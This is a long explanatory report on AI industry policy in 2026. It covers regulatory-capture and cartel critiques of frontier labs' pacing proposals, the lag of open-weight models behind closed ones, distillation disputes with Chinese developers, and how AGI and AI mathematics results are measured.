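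Anthropic's own evaluator does not appear to meet the framework's standard that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could survive losing the contract, though the team working on it might not. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude.

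The same article questions METR's independence. It says METR claims to take no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. METR says it is funded by donations and has taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The largest gift it has announced, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a charitable programme run by TED.

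METR has a small documented link to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the foundation gave $265,000 to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team before becoming independent in 2023. Free access to companies' models is probably a bigger concern, because a company that disliked METR's findings could stop providing it.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further and claims that Anthropic, its investors or its founders' circle directly control all the institutions its proposed rules would rely on. Overlapping friendships and donors don't amount to control. But the overlap could become more serious if Anthropic's founders give away most of their fortunes, as they have pledged to do, because a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic can still depend on donations from the company's founders.

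The evaluators also don't yet have the access Amodei promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but are withholding some information, partly to protect trade secrets. That makes Anthropic's voluntary measures hard to check. The company says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that for 14 days after training a frontier model it won't use that model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work.

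A stronger arrangement would begin with government evaluators. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would hand evaluation to private firms only gradually, with government approval, and would let officials step in if those firms failed. Its passage on when federal law should override state law is almost word for word the same as Anthropic's, so the paper is not wholly independent support for Anthropic's ideas.

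### Whether pacing would create a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict what they sell so they can earn more. The American Conservative argues that pacing would work the same way. Each leading lab spends enormous sums on training because the others do, and an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less without fear of a competitor overtaking them. The article compares the plan to a Depression-era proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. Amodei gives the critics some support when he writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

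On September 18, six days after that essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers believe the company leaders' public support for a slowdown is an illegal agreement among competitors.

In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned together against the trucking industry, holding that companies may jointly seek laws that hurt their competitors. A private promise among labs to slow down has no such protection. OpenAI's plan would bind the companies less than Amodei's proposed law, but it is more exposed to the cartel charge.

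Similar speeches don't prove an agreement, but OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to the Los Angeles Times. The plaintiffs will presumably want to know what the companies said to each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better, because it could let companies share safety findings without letting them agree on release dates.

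A slowdown would also be a risky way for Anthropic to make money. The company needs fast-growing sales to meet its spending commitments, and the advantage of having the best model would shrink if other developers kept going. American labs can't make Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek slow down with them.

AI companies such as Anthropic can ask Washington to restrict the chips that Chinese developers buy. Amodei supports three bills on chip exports, which Mowshowitz lists. Export controls raise Chinese developers' costs and cost Anthropic almost nothing, so of all Amodei's proposals, they best fit the critics' theory of a commercial motive. He defends them on grounds of national security, and he was already calling for them in October 2024, before Chinese open models were taking much business from anyone.

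### What the companies did about actual bills

Companies can easily publish proposals, so how they respond to actual bills is better evidence. The first big test was California's SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, including removing a proposed state agency. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public false confidence.

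A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic asked that similar federal duties apply only to established frontier developers, to avoid burdening start-ups. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by following federal or European arrangements instead.

SB 53 places very little burden on Anthropic. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the company earned in about eight minutes at its summer rate of revenue. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy the law and uses a different one in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

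Those facts suggest that the companies have been better at keeping rules weak than at turning them against rivals. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues came to a similar view in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) after interviewing 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them said that companies exert influence by shaping which problems lawmakers discuss, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These are expert opinions, and the study did not measure how much influence the companies had.

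Anthropic has argued against its apparent interest on federal pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws. A large company usually prefers one lenient national rule to fifty state ones, and in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that three months later Amodei opposed a Republican plan to block state AI laws for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He now wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also says complying with that law should not protect a company from lawsuits, although such protection is one of the most valuable things an industry can get from regulation.

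*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Amodei's principles are closest to the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. None of the three would override stronger state laws. If Anthropic lobbied hard for the SAFE AI Act, the charge of regulatory capture would be difficult to sustain, because the company would be asking for evaluators it could neither choose nor pay.

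Much more money has gone into fighting regulation than into supporting it. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, had raised or been promised $125 million by early 2026. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman and his wife. Brockman gave as an individual, but he is also one of the two people credited with writing OpenAI's proposal for limits, so it is unclear whether the donation or the proposal reflects his priorities.

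In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, one of the group's founders, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which may help explain the matching passages on pre-emption. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals. Supporters of safeguards had less money than their opponents at the start of the year, but Anthropic is now rich enough to change that.

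### The White House's answer

President Trump at first called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. But on September 29 he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he said was "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this work.

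No court can enforce the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Huang and Zuckerberg, who had fought a self-regulatory body in August, could sign the Accord without giving up much.

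The Accord doesn't bar anyone from building a model, so it isn't a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense. It could still help its signatories if customers or officials began to treat their shared standards as a mark of safety, because smaller developers had no part in the agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy with the government's unpublished rules for frontier models, which officials had discussed at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. A small company can't work out the cost of rules it hasn't seen. Under Anthropic's proposed threshold, it would at least know whether the rules applied to it.

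## Whether open models weaken the leading companies

A company has more reason to want rules that burden its rivals when those rivals are taking its customers. Open models now process a large share of the text that software developers send to AI, but earn very little of the revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI can still charge a premium because their best models are a few months ahead, so the threat from open models depends on how long that lead is and whether the two companies can keep it.

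### Two earlier alarms

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", by a Google engineer. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks hobbyists were adapting them for a few hundred dollars. The engineer thought people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

No free model was comparable at the time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* calls the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in July 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. That model scores 113 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, while OpenAI's GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores 126. OpenAI now takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so many customers have been willing to pay for a more capable model.

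The second alarm was better founded. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first model of that kind, o1, only four months earlier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store and that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20%. Investors apparently feared that cheap models would need fewer chips, the opposite of what Jensen Huang expects. But by July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall, and OpenAI had meanwhile raised its $40 billion for AGI research.

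### How to measure a gap in months

Researchers can express a closed model's lead in months by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scores 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on November 4.

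By December 3 the gap was 93 days. Neither model had changed, but 29 more days had passed without a better open one. If no better open model is released by New Year's Day, the gap will be 122 days. Open models therefore look closer to closed ones just after an open release than just before the next. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on December 3, two days after its release.

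Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This standard is lenient. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them on many random samples of the test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap rose to six months.

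Several other groups have made estimates:

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | General index, equal score | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | December 3, 2026 | General index, equal score | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026, average | General index, closed model not clearly better | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, stricter version | January–May 2026, average | General index, open model's score higher | 6 months |
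| Mozilla | Data to September 1, 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Raschka requires an equal score, so his three months should be compared with Epoch's six, not its four. Epoch's period ended before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who wants the United States to build better open models, thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's median guess in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* was six months, partly because K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The indexes also combine different tests, and nobody has run both methods on the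 same index over the same dates.

Open models lag further in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. But a newer Kimi model might not have changed the result much. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that British testers found K3 far behind the frontier at hacking, although its scores on popular tests were close to those of the best closed models. The gap has still narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports for most of 2025.

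Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch suggests that their developers may tune them more aggressively to these tests, which would explain why they do worse on private ones. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* puts their lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. If that is right, a company that wants a model for unusual work should expect open models to be further behind than Raschka's figure suggests.

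All these estimates leave out models that the companies have not released. That suits a measure of competition, because customers can't buy an unreleased model, but the estimates understate how far open models lag behind what Anthropic can do in its own laboratory.

Open models can also stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows, if the leading models start improving faster. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data to September 1 and found the best open model only three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, which accounts for some of the wider gap, but the American models had also improved a lot.

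There is reason to distrust predictions that open models will soon overtake closed ones, because the gap has narrowed and widened before. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If those rates held, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about eleven months. On another of Mozilla's measures, however, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 and by 3.3 points in summer 2026. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

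### Most of the text, little of the money

Competition from open models has made older AI capabilities very cheap. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 in three years. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced other developers to cut prices in 2024. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered the price anyway, though probably more slowly.

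The newest abilities are still expensive. Kimi K3 cost about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Many customers still paid Anthropic's higher prices.

The best public evidence comes from Vercel, whose "AI Gateway" lets software developers send requests to many models through one service. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, while their share of spending stayed under 4%. Anthropic handled 32% of tokens and received 61% of the spending, so it earned at least 13.8 times as much per token as the open models did.

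By August, open models were handling more than half of Vercel's text traffic, but Anthropic, which has no open models, was receiving nearly two-thirds of the spending. Even if Anthropic had handled all the remaining text, it would have earned nearly twice as much per token as everyone else combined. Google and OpenAI handled some of that text, so the actual ratio was higher. In June, the ratio was about 3.3.

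These figures cover only part of the market, because Vercel's customers are mostly people who build websites and apps, and many of Anthropic's biggest customers buy directly from the company. Tokens are also an uneven measure of work, because some models use far more of them to answer the same question. Mozilla found that open models led in tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, but did not handle more individual requests. Higher prices also do not necessarily mean higher profits, because large models cost more to run, and Anthropic still made an operating loss in the summer.

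Google seems to have lost more to open models than Anthropic has. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that DeepSeek had less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April but was second only to Anthropic by July. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, and the shift was concentrated in consumer apps such as personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in one month. Cheap closed models compete directly with open ones, whereas Anthropic took at least 72% of spending in every kind of high-stakes work Vercel tracks.

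RedMonk argues that raw ability matters less than whether a model is good enough, and thinks open models passed that point between April and July 2026. In Vercel's figures, open models' share of the text nearly doubled between June and August, but Anthropic's share of the spending also rose slightly, although RedMonk's argument implies that customers should have started to leave the expensive models. Developers seem to be using open models for routine jobs, and for new ones that weren't worth doing before, while paying more than ever for difficult work.

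The set of difficult jobs could shrink. An investor quoted in Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. At the price ratio Vercel recorded in June, 5% of the text would still bring in about 42% of the money, but that might not be enough for a company with $895.4 billion of commitments. Anthropic's prospectus lists narrowing differences between models as a risk to its business, and investors can look for signs of this in the company's quarterly revenue.

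### American companies on Chinese models

Most of the best open models are Chinese, so whether open models weaken the leading companies has become a political question as well as a commercial one. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of companies' token use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen.

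On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that start-ups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this adoption a security risk that would take years to undo, and recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

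A ban of that kind would help Anthropic and OpenAI in the short run. A federal contractor that had to give up Kimi K3.1 Pro could switch to Ergo and lose about three months of progress, by Raschka's figures, or pay for a closed model. But the chairs also want the country to build better open models, which would compete with both companies without raising the same security objection. Understanding AI spoke to several people whose organisations already can't use Chinese models for reasons of compliance or image. Those organisations could also use a strong American open model.

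The competition could also weaken without any ban, because Chinese developers have trouble making money from models they give away. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to K3 than to its earlier K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model and keeps its larger Qwen 4 model closed. RedMonk finds that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. State money, including a national fund of about $8 billion, helps to sustain Chinese developers. Moonshot has told investors that it plans a share offering in Hong Kong, so it too will need to turn its popularity into income. If these companies stopped releasing weights, Anthropic and OpenAI could charge more for new capabilities, although the models already published would still hold down the price of existing ones.

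### Distillation

American officials and companies offer another explanation, that Chinese developers keep up by copying stronger models through distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers contain worked solutions, and a model needs far fewer attempts to imitate a solution than the thousands it may need to find one by trial and error.

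In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. In late July, less than a week after K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its own accusations against Chinese developers and hinted at sanctions. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

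Defenders of distillation usually reply that it is a standard technique. Every large developer uses it to make small, cheap models from its own big ones, and The Decoder reports that American supporters of open weights increasingly regard it as legitimate. Defenders can add that the closed companies trained their own models on the work of writers who hadn't agreed to it. These arguments support distillation as a method, but they don't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names. The legal position is less clear than the word "theft" suggests. RedMonk notes that companies complain of broken terms of service, not copyright infringement, because the copyright law is unsettled.

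It is unclear how much distillation contributed to K3. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the trillions used in the first stage of training. They could still matter a lot in the later stages, where a small number of good examples can change how a model works. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story but "clearly nothing close to the whole story". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and size alone would explain much of its improvement.

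In Interconnects, Lambert calls the focus on distillation a blind spot. Models also learn by practising on simulated tasks, and the leading American companies pay outside suppliers enormous sums to build these tasks. Followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same tasks later at a steep discount. On this account, cutting off Moonshot's access to Claude's answers would slow it for a while, but it would find other ways to keep up.

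The next year may help to show who is right. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and closed companies increasingly hide the reasoning that their models write before answering. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation becomes much harder. But the United States tightened Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time, so if the gap grows, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

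### What the closed companies have done about open weights

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google follow their commercial interest, they should become keener on restricting open models as those models improve. Their record only partly fits this prediction.

OpenAI became more open when competition increased. It eventually released GPT-2 in full, then kept the weights of GPT-3 and later models private. Days after R1's success in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss.

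OpenAI gave away very little of commercial value, though. The larger gpt-oss model scores 141 on Epoch's index, slightly below a small closed model that OpenAI had launched in January. A free Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July scores 146. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that scores 150. So OpenAI could compete with Alibaba for developers who wanted free models, without giving its paying customers a reason to leave.

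In July 2026 OpenAI warned policymakers about powerful open weights and then signed the letter defending them. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He was objecting to what open models would do to the industry, and this objection is closer to the critics' account of OpenAI's motives than anything in the company's official proposals.

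Google's open Gemma models are too small to compete much with its paid Gemini models, and it has not released a new generation of Gemma since April. But Google also signed the July letter, and it earns money when its cloud customers run other developers' open models. It has less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to want open models restricted, and it has said less against them.

Anthropic has been the most consistent. It didn't sign the letter, and Dario Amodei opposes a ban but wants the same safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released a model with strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre had reached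 a similar view of the model's abilities twelve days earlier.

Fear of misuse and fear of competition would both lead a company to keep its best model closed. Old models are a better test of motive, because releasing them would add nothing to what criminals can already download. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, scores 128 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, which has been free to download since April 2026, scores 152. Amodei has praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities, yet Anthropic has kept even its old models closed. It may have reasons unrelated to sales. For instance, old weights could help attackers find weaknesses that newer Claude models share. They could also reveal methods useful to competitors. Releasing an old model would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but it would make the company's safety argument more convincing.

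A successful campaign against open models would have produced the opposite of the government's current rules. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House framework reviews closed models before release but leaves out open ones. A rule for closed models alone only delays wider access to their hacking abilities, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but a delay of a few months can be useful. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived. Uren therefore goes too far in arguing that holding back closed models has become pointless now that free ones are nearly as good at hacking.

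The companies have mostly sought barriers against Chinese developers, through export controls on chips and measures against distillation. These barriers would hurt Moonshot just as much if it stopped publishing its weights, and they would leave Meta and Amazon free to publish theirs.

### What a slowdown would cost the leaders

Cheap rival models also increase the revenue a leading company would lose by slowing down. Suppose Anthropic alone stopped improving its models for three months while Moonshot kept its present pace. By Raschka's measure, a free model would then match Anthropic's best, and customers would have little reason to pay many times as much per token for Claude. The release of K3 should therefore have made a company that cared only about money less interested in slowing down.

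Amodei did the opposite, publishing his case for pacing two months after K3. OpenAI followed with its proposal for limits in November. Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on having the best model, while Google could rely on advertising and cloud services if open models caught up. So a real slowdown would most hurt the companies that made the most detailed proposals, which counts in favour of their sincerity.

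However, the conditions companies attach to slowing down limit what they would lose by it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as saying that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If the lead is three months, American companies can slow down by at most three months in total before Chinese ones pass them. This limit is sensible if Chinese models are dangerous, and it also protects Anthropic's sales.

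A 93-day lead already leaves little room for delay. The 60 to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law could use up much of it, although a company could continue other research while it waited. Anthropic's voluntary delay of at least six weeks is nearly half as long as the lead. If Moonshot keeps up its pace, that delay will cost Anthropic a significant amount of money.

Amodei wants to make the lead "as large as possible" so that there is more time for safety. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed in tests throughout the past year, but Americans have kept worrying that China is about to win. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is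 Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks used K3 to make this argument, saying that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

Open models also make the cartel theory less plausible, because a cartel's customers could download Kimi instead. Export controls and defences against distillation would make Kimi a less attractive alternative, and Amodei supports both. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down safely would ask for them too, so his support is weak evidence of his motive.

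American companies can't fully maintain both the accusation of copying and the claim that China would race ahead during a pause. If Moonshot depends heavily on Claude's answers, it would slow down when Claude stopped improving, and American companies could pause for longer than their present lead suggests. If it would race ahead regardless, distillation can't be the main reason it has kept up. Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat in a pause but not stop, which would give the Americans a little more time than the 93 days.

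## What current models can and cannot do

The best closed models are about three months ahead of the best open ones, but that lead doesn't show how far either kind is from AGI. A model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still invent an answer to a factual question. To measure general capability, researchers have to test many abilities and combine the results, and how they combine them can greatly change the overall measurement.

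### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental skills. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. His 32 co-authors come from several sides of the dispute and include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt.

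The test uses a theory that sorts human intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists built the theory over about a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted ten of these abilities for machines and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Their paper describes the tasks and gives examples, so anyone can mark a model by hand. That keeps the test usable as models change, but two markers could give the same model different scores.

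| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

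The mathematics tasks stop at calculus, and GPT-5 scored full marks on them. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would earn no more points in mathematics than GPT-5 did. Hendrycks and his colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure how many ordinary abilities a model has, and brilliance in one subject doesn't add to that number.

GPT-5 is now several generations old, yet research from November 2026 still relied on these scores. Epoch AI's general index covers newer models. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. Scores thus rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 12 more in the ten months after GPT-5. But no score on the index counts as AGI, and the index can't show whether newer models would still score zero for long-term memory.

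### What an average hides

Suppose a model scores 90% on eight abilities and 10% on the other two. Its average score (the arithmetic mean) is 74%, which could be read as three-quarters of the way to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 58%, and its lowest score is 10%.

Hendrycks and his co-authors average ability scores using the arithmetic mean, so a strong ability can make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this because real abilities depend on each other. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of an AI that scores 90% for speed and zero for long-term storage. It earns 9 points towards AGI, although it forgets everything between sessions.

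The geometric mean is flawed too, because one bad score can outweigh the rest. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its storage score is zero. If a more generous marker had given it 1% for storage, the mean would have been 39%. A measure that sensitive is no use for tracking progress. The full list of ten scores is more informative than any summary of it, particularly for an employer who needs to know whether a model has the abilities a certain job requires.

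*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether a model has to act on its own or only do each task when asked. A model could conceivably score 100 and still need a person to decide what to do next.

### Mathematics

No person could read all of Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians relied on Lean to check it. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof on November 21, the day after Alpöge released it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who was not involved, then used his own computer checks to confirm both the proof and a second version less than a two-hundredth as long.

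Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so people have to compare the two. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where agents submitted valid proofs of problems that someone had mistranslated into Lean. The comparison was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library already contained a statement of it only a few lines long.

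This was also the most heavily guided of the year's big results, since Alpöge, an expert, steered Claude for months. OpenAI gave its model much less help with the results it released in October. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI prompted its model only once for most problems, telling it to solve the problem even if it was "open". Each solution used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). People still chose the problems, and earlier mathematicians had done the hard work of stating them precisely.

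OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved 372, or 9%. Of those solutions, 127 came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts that had none. The company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders would probably learn more about the model's limits from a list of those roughly 3,600 failures than from the successes.

In September, the same model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI formalized the whole result in Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic who works with an Anthropic researcher suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

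*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the blogger djbinder published on LessWrong in early December, takes a broader measure. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which takes more patience than insight.

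Ordinary mathematicians use these tools too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics papers acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

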